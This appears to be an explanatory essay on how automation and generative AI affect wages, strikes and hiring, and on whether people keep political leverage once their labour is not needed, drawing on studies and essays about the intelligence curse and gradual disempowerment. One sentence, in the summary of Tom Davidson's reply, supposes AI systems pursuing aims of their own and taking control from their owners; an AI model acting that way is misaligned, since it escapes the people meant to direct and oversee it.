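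3. If it finds one, the two bargain and split the surplus equally. If they failed to agree, the firm would still have the vacancy, which it might automate later.

In Leduc and Liu's model, cheaper automation makes an empty position more valuable, so the firm has less to lose if wage talks fail and the worker has to accept a lower wage. Robots never take over a filled job in this model. Leduc and Liu also tried a version in which they could, but it fitted the data much worse.

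The threat of automation is greatest during booms, when automating a job is most profitable. It therefore holds back pay when low unemployment would normally raise it. Leduc and Liu use this to explain slow American wage growth in the years after the 2008–09 recession. But the option to automate also creates jobs, because firms are more willing to open a position if they can automate it should they fail to fill it. Overall, employment could rise or fall.

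The threat of automation affects wages differently from other ways of weakening workers. In the 2020 version, wages fell slightly in a boom caused by higher demand when firms could respond by automating. When Leduc and Liu removed the changing threat of automation and halved the workers' bargaining share instead, wages still rose slightly in such a boom.

The model reproduces American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity, but none of those data measure employers' ability to threaten automation. The threat could explain the pattern, but so might other causes. The fall in the labour share, from 63% in 2000 to about 56% in 2019 according to Bloomberg News' *Robots Are Hurting U.S. Workers Wages, Regional Fed Study Finds*, also has several possible explanations. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) concludes that automation contributed substantially. *Bargaining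 Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share* (Cauvel and Pacitti, 2021) argues that globalisation, deindustrialisation and new technology all lowered the share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power, which it measures by how much a worker loses when a job ends.

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) compared American workers' pay with an index of how easily machines could do their jobs. Where the threat of automation was greater, pay was lower, even where employers had not adopted the machines, and it rose less with experience in the occupation. The effect was larger where unions were stronger.

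The formula predicts that last finding. The table uses the same job as before, with an outside option of £20 and a machine that costs £30.

| Worker's bargaining share | Wage without the machine | Wage with the machine | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £26 | £22 | £4 |
| 50% | £35 | £25 | £10 |
| 80% | £44 | £28 | £16 |

Workers with a strong union can lose more, though they still earn more than the others afterwards. But a union might stop the employer from using the machine. The threat then wouldn't be credible, and the wage could stay at £44. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

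### Robots and employer power in Germany

*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) found the opposite pattern in Germany. Robots there seem to have strengthened employers only where unions were weak. The study covers manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2018 and measures employer power by the markdown, the revenue an extra worker brings in divided by the wage. The average markdown was 1.27, so workers received about 79 cents of each extra euro they generated. At the median plant, they received 89 cents.

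Byambasuren then estimated how exposed each district was to new robots in the car industry, based on how many local people worked in that industry. Local conditions could affect both robot adoption and pay, so the study used robot installations in six other European countries to isolate the part of the change that didn't originate in Germany. Only about 7% of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, so many workers in exposed districts had employers that could buy robots but hadn't.

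Across all workers, robot exposure had no detectable effect on markdowns. The clear exception was routine workers in East German districts with below-median union coverage. For them, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the markdown by about 0.05. Starting from the German average for routine workers, that would reduce their pay from about 77 cents to 75 cents for each extra euro of revenue they generate. In districts with higher coverage, the estimate was roughly a tenth as large and indistinguishable from zero.

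The effect makes sense in those districts because East Germany has fewer and smaller employers and its workers are reluctant to move west, so their outside options are poor. Earlier research also found that robots displaced more workers where union coverage was low, which would make the threat more believable there. In West German districts with low coverage, the estimate was similar in size but too imprecise to rule out zero.

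The evidence is still thin. Byambasuren examined twelve combinations of region, union coverage and type of work. If the tests were independent, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold by luck. The result also loses significance under the stricter of two statistical tests when the analysis includes robots in other industries.

The effect may also not have come from the threat alone. Byambasuren found that controlling for the robots firms had actually installed made little difference, but the data on installed robots cover only 2014 to 2018, when exposure had no significant effect on routine workers to begin with. Plants in exposed districts also cut routine jobs, so some of these workers faced actual replacement.

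Arnoud and Byambasuren may both be right, because they measured different things in different countries. American unions might win high pay without being able to block machines, while German employers need the agreement of elected works councils for many day-to-day decisions. Neither study tests this explanation.

### Why rigid wages can make automation wasteful

In the bargaining formula, the wage adjusts when a machine becomes available, but in practice it sometimes can't. A union contract may fix pay across an industry, a licensing rule may keep it high, or a firm may pay above the going rate so that staff work hard and stay. The employer then has to choose between paying the full wage and automating.

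Suppose a job pays £30 an hour, the worker could earn £20 elsewhere and a machine could do the work for £25. If the firm automates, it gains £5 an hour but the worker loses £10, so society loses £5. This is because the machine uses £25 of resources, while keeping the worker in the job gives up only the £20 of output they could produce elsewhere. The remaining £10 of the wage is a rent, which is only a transfer from the firm to the worker.

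Automation would have been worthwhile if the machine had cost £15, because the firm would have gained £15, more than the worker lost. Automation is wasteful when the machine costs less than the wage but more than the worker's outside option. This is one argument for taxing some kinds of automation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, call this loss of worker rents "rent dissipation." They show that firms tend to first automate high-rent jobs, which pay more than they need to, because replacing those workers saves the most money, even if machines are no better at those jobs than at others. This can be inefficient because high wages have already led firms to hire too few people for those jobs, so workers displaced by automation would have added more there than they would elsewhere.

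A pay cut to £24 would have been better for both sides than the £25 machine. The firm would have saved £6 instead of £5, and the worker would have kept £4 of the rent. A machine mostly moves income from workers to employers when pay can adjust, but when it can't, workers lose their jobs and part of the income disappears. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that this loss wouldn't arise if the two sides could bargain efficiently over both employment and pay, but they argue that wages often don't adjust enough.

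Monopsony power can also cause excessive automation, even though it holds wages down. Suppose a firm employs ten people at £20 an hour and has to offer £21 to attract an eleventh. If it must then pay everyone £21, the new worker adds £31 an hour to the wage bill. The firm will prefer a machine that costs £25 an hour, although a person would have done the same work for £21.

### Rents and automation in the United States, 1980 to 2016

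Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how large these losses were in the United States. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country, and compared each group's pay in 1980 with its pay around 2016. To measure automation, they calculated how much of the fall in each industry's labour share could be explained by robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They then attributed that part of the fall to the groups that did the industry's routine work. People with postgraduate degrees lost few of their tasks, while many groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15–20% of theirs.

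They looked for lost rents in two ways. The first was to compare people within the same group. The lower-paid members probably earned no rents, so automation could reduce their pay only by lowering demand for the whole group. Better-paid members could also lose rents, so their pay could fall further. For each additional 10 percentage points of tasks lost to machines, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of a group and by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top it fell by about as much as at the bottom, perhaps because machines couldn't do some of the best-paid jobs.

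Acemoglu and Restrepo's second method was to track whether people moved out of high-rent jobs. They identified these jobs by their pay compared with that of similar workers elsewhere, how much pay people lost after being laid off, and how rarely people quit. Quit rates are useful because people have less reason to stay in a job whose high pay only makes up for bad conditions. On every measure, automation moved people out of high-rent jobs. The estimates imply that the lost jobs had paid between 19% and 45% more than those workers could earn elsewhere, with a central figure of 35%.

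Acemoglu and Restrepo used that central figure to calculate the effect on the whole economy.

| Effect of automation, 1980–2016 | Ignoring lost rents | Including lost rents |
|---|---|---|
| Average real wage | +4.5% | +0.5% |
| Real wage of men without a degree | −2.4% | −8.0% |
| Real wage of women without a degree | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| Productivity | +3.0% | +0.3% |

On these figures, lost rents cancelled 90% of the productivity gain from automation. If the lost jobs had paid only 20% above the alternative, lost rents would have cancelled 60% of the gain. Automation also accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups, and about a fifth of that 52% comes from lost rents.

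The evidence that automation removed high-rent jobs is fairly strong, because very different methods give similar estimates. The productivity result is much less certain, because it assumes that every automated task became 30% cheaper, a figure that comes from industrial robots in manufacturing. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula, the direct gain is roughly proportional to this saving. If machines saved 60%, lost rents would cancel a little under half of the gain, and if they saved 15%, automation would have reduced productivity. Part of the lost rent could also be due to unions weakening for unrelated reasons in the industries that automated most, although the results hold up when Acemoglu and Restrepo control for the share of each group that worked in manufacturing.

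Generative AI could have a different effect, because these data end in 2016 and the method assumes that machines took over only routine tasks. But employers would have an incentive to automate high-rent jobs first with any technology that can do them.

### When workers hold the last human step

Automation can also strengthen workers' bargaining position. In the building survey example, an hour on the last of the ten steps was worth up to £91 once software did the other nine. A surveyor with an outside option of £20 an hour who received half the surplus would earn £55.50 an hour.

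That assumes the firm can't find another surveyor. If it could hire one for £25, including search costs, this surveyor's value to the firm would be only £25 and the wage would be £22.50. A union that included every qualified surveyor could restore the higher wage, because firms could no longer replace one member with another. Collective bargaining therefore makes the most difference when the work is essential but individual workers are interchangeable.

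A small group's pay demands are also cheaper to meet. Doubling the surveyor's pay from £20 to £40 adds £20 to the cost of a survey. When people did all ten steps, doubling everyone's pay would have added £200.

Byambasuren's account of German unions fits this reasoning. Employers supported a 2015 law against single-occupation unions partly because groups of hard-to-replace workers were threatening to strike. The study's estimates suggest that robots might have weakened employers' power over people doing non-routine cognitive work, but the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

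When surveyors use their bargaining power to raise their pay, they give firms more reason to automate the last step. A firm that pays its surveyor £22.50 an hour would not buy a machine that costs £40 an hour, but a firm that pays £55.50 would. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that American industries with higher rents automated more. The surveyors' power could still last if the step is very hard to automate.

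### Strikes when AI can keep working

A strike pressures an employer by making each day without an agreement expensive. Suppose a parcel depot takes in £100,000 a day before wages but after all other costs, pays £60,000 of that to its staff and keeps £40,000. If everyone strikes and the depot closes, it loses that £40,000 a day. Now suppose that AI and robots could keep part of the depot running for £10,000 a day.

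| Share of income the machines can maintain | Depot's daily profit during the strike | Compared with a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| None (depot closes) | £0 | −£40,000 |
| 30% | £20,000 | −£20,000 |
| 50% | £40,000 | No change |
| 70% | £60,000 | +£20,000 |

The staff lose £60,000 a day in every row. The strike stops costing the depot money once the machines can maintain half its income, so AI can make a strike ineffective without being able to do everyone's job.

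If the machines could maintain 70% indefinitely, the depot would do better to replace its staff whether or not they went on strike. More likely, it could cope only for a while. Unusual parcels would pile up, equipment would need repair and customers would start to leave, so the depot's losses would grow as the strike went on. A one-day walkout would achieve very little. A longer one might succeed, but only if the strikers' savings or strike fund lasted until the losses mounted.

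The power of a strike also depends on who joins it. If machines can sort and load parcels but only people can clear them through customs, a strike by the customs staff could stop most of the business. The sorters would have little power on their own, but much more if the customs staff joined them. The customs staff might prefer a separate deal, though, since the depot can afford to pay a few people well.

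If AI can do all the work for less than the staff could earn elsewhere, a strike puts no economic pressure on the firm from within. Any remaining pressure has to come from outside, such as from customers who object or a government that steps in.

Workers who expect to reach that point have a reason to bargain while the employer still needs them. A pay rise makes a machine more attractive to the firm, but severance pay makes it less attractive, because the firm owes it only if it automates. For example, the worker who earns £30 an hour and could earn £20 elsewhere would lose £10 an hour if replaced. If a strike won compensation equal to that loss, the firm would no longer buy the £25 machine, since it would save £5 and owe £10. It would still buy a £15 machine and keep £5 of the £15 saving, and the worker would be no worse off as long as the £20 job was still there.

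## What has happened to pay and mobility since 2022

The bargaining formula implies that AI could lower people's pay without taking their jobs. The best evidence that this has begun is from the United States, where pay in the office jobs most exposed to AI seems to have fallen behind pay in other jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Other studies find little or no effect on pay. The clearest change in employment is that companies have hired fewer young people for these office jobs.

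### Pay in exposed occupations

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. They looked only at industries that rely on office work, such as information, finance and professional services, and used two datasets:

- A government survey of employers gives median hourly pay and employment in each occupation and industry. Their sample covers 431 occupations in 37 industries from 2018 to 2025.
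- Revelio, a database built from online CVs and professional profiles, follows about 1.7 million combinations of firm, occupation and city from 2018 to June 2026. It includes the wages that employers advertise. It also estimates starting wages for new positions, using job adverts, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey.

Azar and colleagues measured an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks, from 0 to 1, that language models can do or speed up. This score depends on what the job involved before ChatGPT, so employers' later decisions can't affect it. They then compared occupations with different scores in the same industry and year or, in the Revelio data, in the same firm and year. A bad year at a bank, for example, should affect both its analysts and its security guards, so it shouldn't distort the comparison.

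The table shows how the 90th percentile of exposure has fared relative to the 10th since 2022.

| Outcome | Change relative to less exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised wages, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wages, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Employment, 2023–2025 | No detectable change |
| Workers moving straight to another job, 2023–2026 | −2.8 percentage points a year |

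The effect is larger for new jobs, probably because employers can change starting offers more easily than the pay of existing staff. The gap in median pay narrowed from 6.7% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025, while the gap in starting wages kept growing.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Azar and colleagues weighted the government data to make exposed and less exposed occupations more comparable. Without those weights, the average effect on median pay since 2023 falls from 4.6% to about 1.3% for the same difference in exposure. In the Revelio data, counting every combination of firm, occupation and city equally cuts the average effect on starting wages from 5.8% to about 2.5%. The effect was also larger in firms with more than 250 employees, and in the information industry than in finance or professional services.

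By 2026, the gap in starting wages was largest for junior positions, at 7.5%, compared with 3.2% for mid-level positions and a statistically insignificant 1.8% for senior ones. Juniors over 40 lost at least as much as younger ones, so the effect depends on rank more than age. The overall gap of 10.8% is larger than the gap at any of the three levels, so part of it may reflect a change in which levels exposed occupations were hiring for. Differences between the samples could also explain the discrepancy.

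### Fewer moves and more employer power

Before ChatGPT, about 9.7% of the workers in Azar and colleagues' sample moved straight to another job each year, which makes a relative fall of 2.8 points large. Exposed workers didn't become more likely to leave for a long spell without a job, so they seem to have stayed in their jobs rather than been pushed out. If they stayed because they had fewer rival offers, their employers could pay them less.

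Azar and colleagues tested this with the separation elasticity, the percentage change in the rate at which workers leave when their wage rises by 1%. Their average estimate is about −2.3. If 20 of a firm's 100 workers normally leave each year, a 10% pay cut would raise that to nearly 25. If the elasticity were −1, only 22 would leave. An elasticity closer to zero means an employer has more monopsony power, because fewer workers leave when it cuts pay.

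Firms may also raise pay because people are leaving, which would distort a simple comparison of wages and departures. Azar and colleagues therefore used only the part of a firm's pay that reflects how generously it pays in general, which they estimated from its other occupations. They found that the elasticity moved towards zero after ChatGPT's release at every level of exposure, and furthest in the most exposed occupations.

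They also used a standard formula to convert these elasticities into pay gaps. The gap between what a worker adds and what the worker earns, as a share of the wage, is 1 ÷ (2 × the size of the elasticity).

| | Elasticity before | Elasticity after | Pay gap before | Pay gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | −1.9 | −1.4 | 27% | 37% |
| Most exposed fifth | −5.2 | −2.9 | 10% | 17% |

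The pay gap grew by 7 percentage points in the most exposed fifth, a 75% increase, and by 10 points in the least exposed fifth, a 38% increase. If workers' output had stayed the same, these changes would have cut pay by about 6% in the most exposed fifth and 7% in the least exposed. On this formula, greater employer power can't explain why exposed workers' pay fell behind. The pattern looks more like a general loss of bargaining power as the job market cooled.

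Azar and colleagues treat the formula as an illustration. They add that their results don't require a separate rise in monopsony power, because lower demand for exposed work would also leave workers with fewer offers. The relative fall in job moves is better evidence that AI weakened the position of exposed workers in particular.

### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees, up to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had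 no comparable gap.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than other young people. The gap is compatible with Azar and colleagues' finding of no change in total employment, since 22- to 25-year-olds made up only about 7% of the payroll sample. A 19% shortfall in such a small group would lower total employment by under 1.5%.

The result may not apply to the whole country, because the sample has too many large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a national household survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps in the two sources were similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed most for education, health and public administration.

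Base pay barely changed with exposure. Among new recruits, young people's starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure, and older people's rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. This conflicts with the fall in starting wages that Azar and colleagues found. The payroll data record what people were paid, but leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in highly paid office jobs. Revelio's starting wages are partly estimated, but advertised wages, which are not estimated, also fell. Unlike the payroll study, Azar and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm and only in office-based industries. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

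### AI users in Denmark

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, so they don't show whether anyone used it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users earned 4–9% more than similar non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed. Up to December 2024, using a chatbot had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

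Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But people often change occupation to earn more, so this doesn't show that chatbots caused the faster earnings growth.

Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but young people's share of jobs fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in that share.

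### Why the studies disagree

The three studies answer different questions.

| Study | Comparison | Place and latest data | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations | US, June 2026 | Lower in exposed occupations |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations, by age | US, June 2026 | Little difference in base pay |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users and non-users in the same occupation | Denmark, December 2024 | None above 2% on average |

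Suppose AI lowers the pay of every bookkeeper by 5%, whether or not they use it. Comparing bookkeepers with electricians would reveal the fall, but comparing bookkeepers who use AI with those who don't would show no effect. The threat of automation works this way, because it can lower pay even at firms that never automate. Firms that don't yet use much AI might also stop hiring juniors because they expect it to improve.

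Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept" and give reasons to think it is small. The 11 occupations they studied accounted for a steady 20% of all Danish hours and earnings, which is fairly good evidence against a large general effect. They also report that 99.5% of non-users said AI hadn't affected their earnings. This is weaker evidence, since people may not know about a pay rise they would have received without AI.

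The Danish data also stop early, but timing can't fully explain why the Danish and American results differ, because the gap in American median pay was already 6.7% in 2024. Denmark's wage-setting system doesn't fully explain the difference either. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even in occupations where people negotiate their own pay.

### Automating and assisting

The exposure score counts a task whether AI would replace the worker or help them. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, separated the two using records of how people use the chatbot Claude. They classed use as automation when users handed over a whole task and as augmentation when users worked on it with Claude. Wages were lower in occupations with more automating use and higher in those with more augmenting use.

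The study reports that 1% more automating use goes with 2.3% lower wages, and 1% more augmenting use with 2.5% higher wages. These estimates imply that an occupation with 10% more automating use would pay about 20% less, which is hard to believe, so the direction of each relationship is more informative than its size. The study also compares different occupations in a single year, so it doesn't show that the type of use changed wages. Software developers and university teachers, for example, use Claude mostly as an assistant, but they were well paid long before it existed.

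The payroll study offers better evidence because it follows employment over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in automating use. Augmenting use had no such effect on this group and was associated with about 2% higher employment among workers over 40. These results suggest that exposure scores mix two opposite effects. If so, Azar and colleagues' average could combine larger losses in some exposed occupations with gains in others.

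### Relative pay and average pay

All the American estimates compare one group of jobs with another, so they can't show whether AI has raised or lowered pay on average. Suppose half of workers are in exposed occupations and their pay falls behind everyone else's by 5 percentage points. At least four different things could have happened:

| Effect of AI | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Average |
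|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers pay in exposed occupations | −5% | 0% | −2.5% |
| Raises pay elsewhere | 0% | +5% | +2.5% |
| Raises all pay, but unequally | +5% | +10% | +7.5% |
| Lowers all pay, but unequally | −10% | −5% | −7.5% |

The result of the comparison is the same in every row. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, for example, pay falls in cognitive occupations but rises by far more in others. But if people who can't find office work look for jobs as carers or drivers, they may push down pay there too. The gap between the groups would then shrink even though more people were worse off.

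### Remote work, interest rates and slow hiring

Remote work also affected office jobs after 2022. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that it explains much of the fall in junior hiring, since people can often do AI-exposed jobs from home, where new recruits may learn less. In their data, accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and the fall in hiring. In the payroll data it makes less difference, reducing the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 18 to 15 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to replicate Lambert and Schindler's method and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Azar and colleagues' pay results change little when remote work is taken into account.

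Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet point to interest rates as an explanation, since they began rising in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The 18-point gap doesn't change after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But that measure mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect on office jobs. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked, which is better evidence against this explanation.

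A third explanation is that employers have been hiring and firing less. William Rodgers and Alice Louise Kassens argue that this hurts young people most, because they don't yet have a job to keep. It could also explain some of the fall in job moves. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, whose hiring patterns differ less between exposed and other jobs.

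Education is harder to rule out. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to 9. This could mean that the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or that AI is best at replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

The timing also suggests that AI was at most part of the cause at first. Relative to other jobs, young people's employment in exposed jobs had already risen and fallen sharply during the pandemic, and it was back to about its old level by November 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll results each month, attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to other causes. Yet Azar and colleagues find lower starting wages and fewer departures as early as 2023, when most firms had barely begun to use AI. Their stricter tests, which compare jobs within the same detailed occupation, still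 show lower starting wages, but they rely on small differences in what people with the same occupation do at different firms.

The case that AI is a cause is strongest for the changes since 2024, because the hiring gap has kept widening and is largest where people use AI to automate work. The case is weaker for pay than for hiring, since base pay has changed little in the best payroll data.

### The labour share: technology or policy?

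The American labour share fell by about 7 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, and Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* reports that it reached a record low in 2026. AI may have added to the latest fall, but it can't have caused the earlier one, which came before generative AI was in wide use. Workers briefly had more bargaining power than employers during the pandemic, when staff were hard to find, but their position has worsened since. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, finds that returns on capital rose after the pandemic and remained unusually high in early 2026.

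The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with close ties to trade unions, blames policy for workers' long loss of bargaining power. It argues that governments tolerated high unemployment, allowed unions and minimum wages to weaken, and signed trade agreements that favoured employers. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in their estimates for 1980 to 2016, give automation a much larger role than the institute does.

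The two explanations are partly compatible, because the effect of a technology can depend on policy. In Germany, for example, the effect of robots seems to have depended on union coverage. But weak unions or high unemployment would affect many kinds of workers at once, so they can help explain why the labour share has fallen for decades, but they don't as easily explain why pay in exposed jobs would have fallen behind pay in other jobs at the same firm since 2022.

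Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank, said in October 2026 that AI was limiting workers' bargaining power in Europe, according to iTnews' *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power*. WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reports that he expects companies' growing use of AI to weaken employees' position and leave them financially worse off. Three weeks earlier, he had said that the bank saw no significant pressure on wages despite rising inflation, as trend.at's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reported. A loss of bargaining power could explain weak pay growth at a time of rising prices, but so could other things, such as a slow economy. The Danish records show no sign of an effect on pay up to the end of 2024, so if Lane is right about Europe as a whole, the change is probably recent.

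## Whether people keep political leverage when their labour is not needed

Workers who lose bargaining power with their employers don't necessarily lose influence over their government. A retired cleaner in France earns no wage, but politicians still want her vote. Nor does bargaining power guarantee political influence. A foreign engineer in a Gulf state may earn a high salary because firms compete for engineers, but can't vote there. Unlike an employer, which needs particular workers, a government depends on the population as a whole. Full automation would end the government's need for people's labour, shrink its revenue from wage taxes and perhaps replace its soldiers. People would still have votes, but those votes might count for less if the government needed nothing else from them.

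### The intelligence curse

Rudolf Laine argues that AI that replaces labour will reduce society's incentive to care about people and entrench those who already hold power. Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, named this idea after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than others. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in people for two reasons: people bring in money, and people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting.
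2. AI will bring in the money without people.
3. Spending on schools, health care and wages will then earn no return.
4. Governments and companies mostly follow their incentives, so they will spend less on people and respect their rights less.

Demand for relational work may not be enough to preserve people's political leverage. Parents may always want a human teacher, but Drago and Laine point out that a government with no use for educated workers would have less reason to fund schools.

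However, the second step removes only the first reason for investing in people, their economic value. A government that could lose the next election still has to please voters, even if they bring it no revenue. The argument therefore works only if people also lose their ability to threaten those in power. Drago and Laine make a good case that this could happen in autocracies, where surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless, but they think democracies with strong institutions might escape the curse.

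### How the economy and the state could weaken people together

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people in democracies could also lose political leverage. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also because institutions can't run without them. Tax collectors rely on most people paying willingly, and a government that pushes its soldiers and police too far risks having them refuse orders. AI could end this second kind of influence without anyone planning it, as companies and governments replace people to keep up with their rivals.

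Compensating people for lost wages could further weaken their political leverage. Suppose automation cuts wages and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. A household that used to pay £10,000 a year in tax now receives £25,000. It may be better off, but it now relies on the government for income, and the government no longer needs its taxes. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies could spend part of their growing income on lobbying against the tax, as tobacco companies did against regulation.

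In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, because people would still own the machines and receive the income from them. He expects power to become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials, and sees little reason why they would lose it unless AI systems pursued aims of their own. This is a reasonable reply, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no capital. Davidson agrees that governments would have less incentive to put their citizens first.

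He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises accounts of gradual change for neglecting how people organise and fight back. It notes that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about open conflict and assumes that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolution. However, resistance would be most effective while the economy and the army still needed people, and people might have lost much of that leverage by the time the danger was obvious.

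### Why rulers shared power in the past

Considerable historical evidence supports the first step of the intelligence curse. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to prevent unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, reportedly said he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen showing that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was high.

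*Crisis without Collapse* also contains a formal model in which an elite gives people just enough to make revolt not worth attempting. Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 50 a year to the population and has a 40% chance of success. Ignoring the costs of fighting, people would settle for 20. If surveillance and drones reduced the chance to 4%, they would settle for 2. Nobody revolts in either case, so a lack of uprisings doesn't show that people have much influence. (The paper concedes that such a model can't explain the uprisings that do happen.)

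Threats of revolt usually pass, so people have reason to distrust promises an elite makes during a crisis. Giving people the vote makes those promises harder to break. This suggests that democracy could survive for some time after people stopped posing a threat, since the vote was partly meant to protect them once the threat had passed. But in the past the threat could always return, and AI might remove it permanently.

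In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of theories about the rise of democracy, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries with more privately owned guns aren't noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's help to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolt, because crowds and strikes can also bring down a government.

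War with other countries gave rulers another reason to share power. They needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them, and the vote was a way to compensate soldiers and taxpayers. Most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of a major war. Industrialists also came to need educated workers, which made public schools more appealing to them. But von Knebel notes that schooling took decades to produce benefits, which all employers shared, so an individual factory owner had little reason to support it.

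Being needed for their work has never been enough to give people political power. Russian landowners depended on the labour of serfs, who had no political rights. The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* argues that people have power only if they can coordinate and can either withhold something the state needs or fight the state. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were scattered and mostly couldn't read, which made it hard to coordinate. Soviet citizens could read and had modern communications, but surveillance and censorship kept them from organising. AI surveillance could therefore weaken people politically even while employers still needed their work.

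*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that researchers don't agree on what caused democracy. If it had several causes, it could probably survive the loss of one. But AI could make governments less dependent on workers, taxpayers and soldiers at around the same time.

Pensioners are an important counterexample to the intelligence curse. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to grow old and don't want their parents to be poor. Under full automation, few workers would be left to take pensioners' side, but almost everyone would be in a pensioner's position, and together they would make up a very large group of voters. Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep their influence without working, as long as elections still decide who governs.

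### What oil states show

Political scientists call countries "rentier states" if their governments get their income largely from a resource such as oil. Rulers can use the money to keep taxes low and reward supporters, so they need less from everyone else. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this view in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Greater reliance seemed to go with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

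Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and found that the curse began only around 1980. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half the rate after 1980.

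Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo compared oil states with their own past instead of with countries without oil. Many oil states became more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further towards democracy.

This reply is convincing about the timing, but the estimated effect is fairly small and depends on when the curse is assumed to start. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the starting date is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low for autocracies, because the calculation also includes democracies, where other studies find that oil has no effect on average.

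Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from a consensus on how oil affects politics than they were a decade earlier. They mention the theory that oil stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. Norway fits the theory because it was a stable democracy with little corruption long before it found oil.

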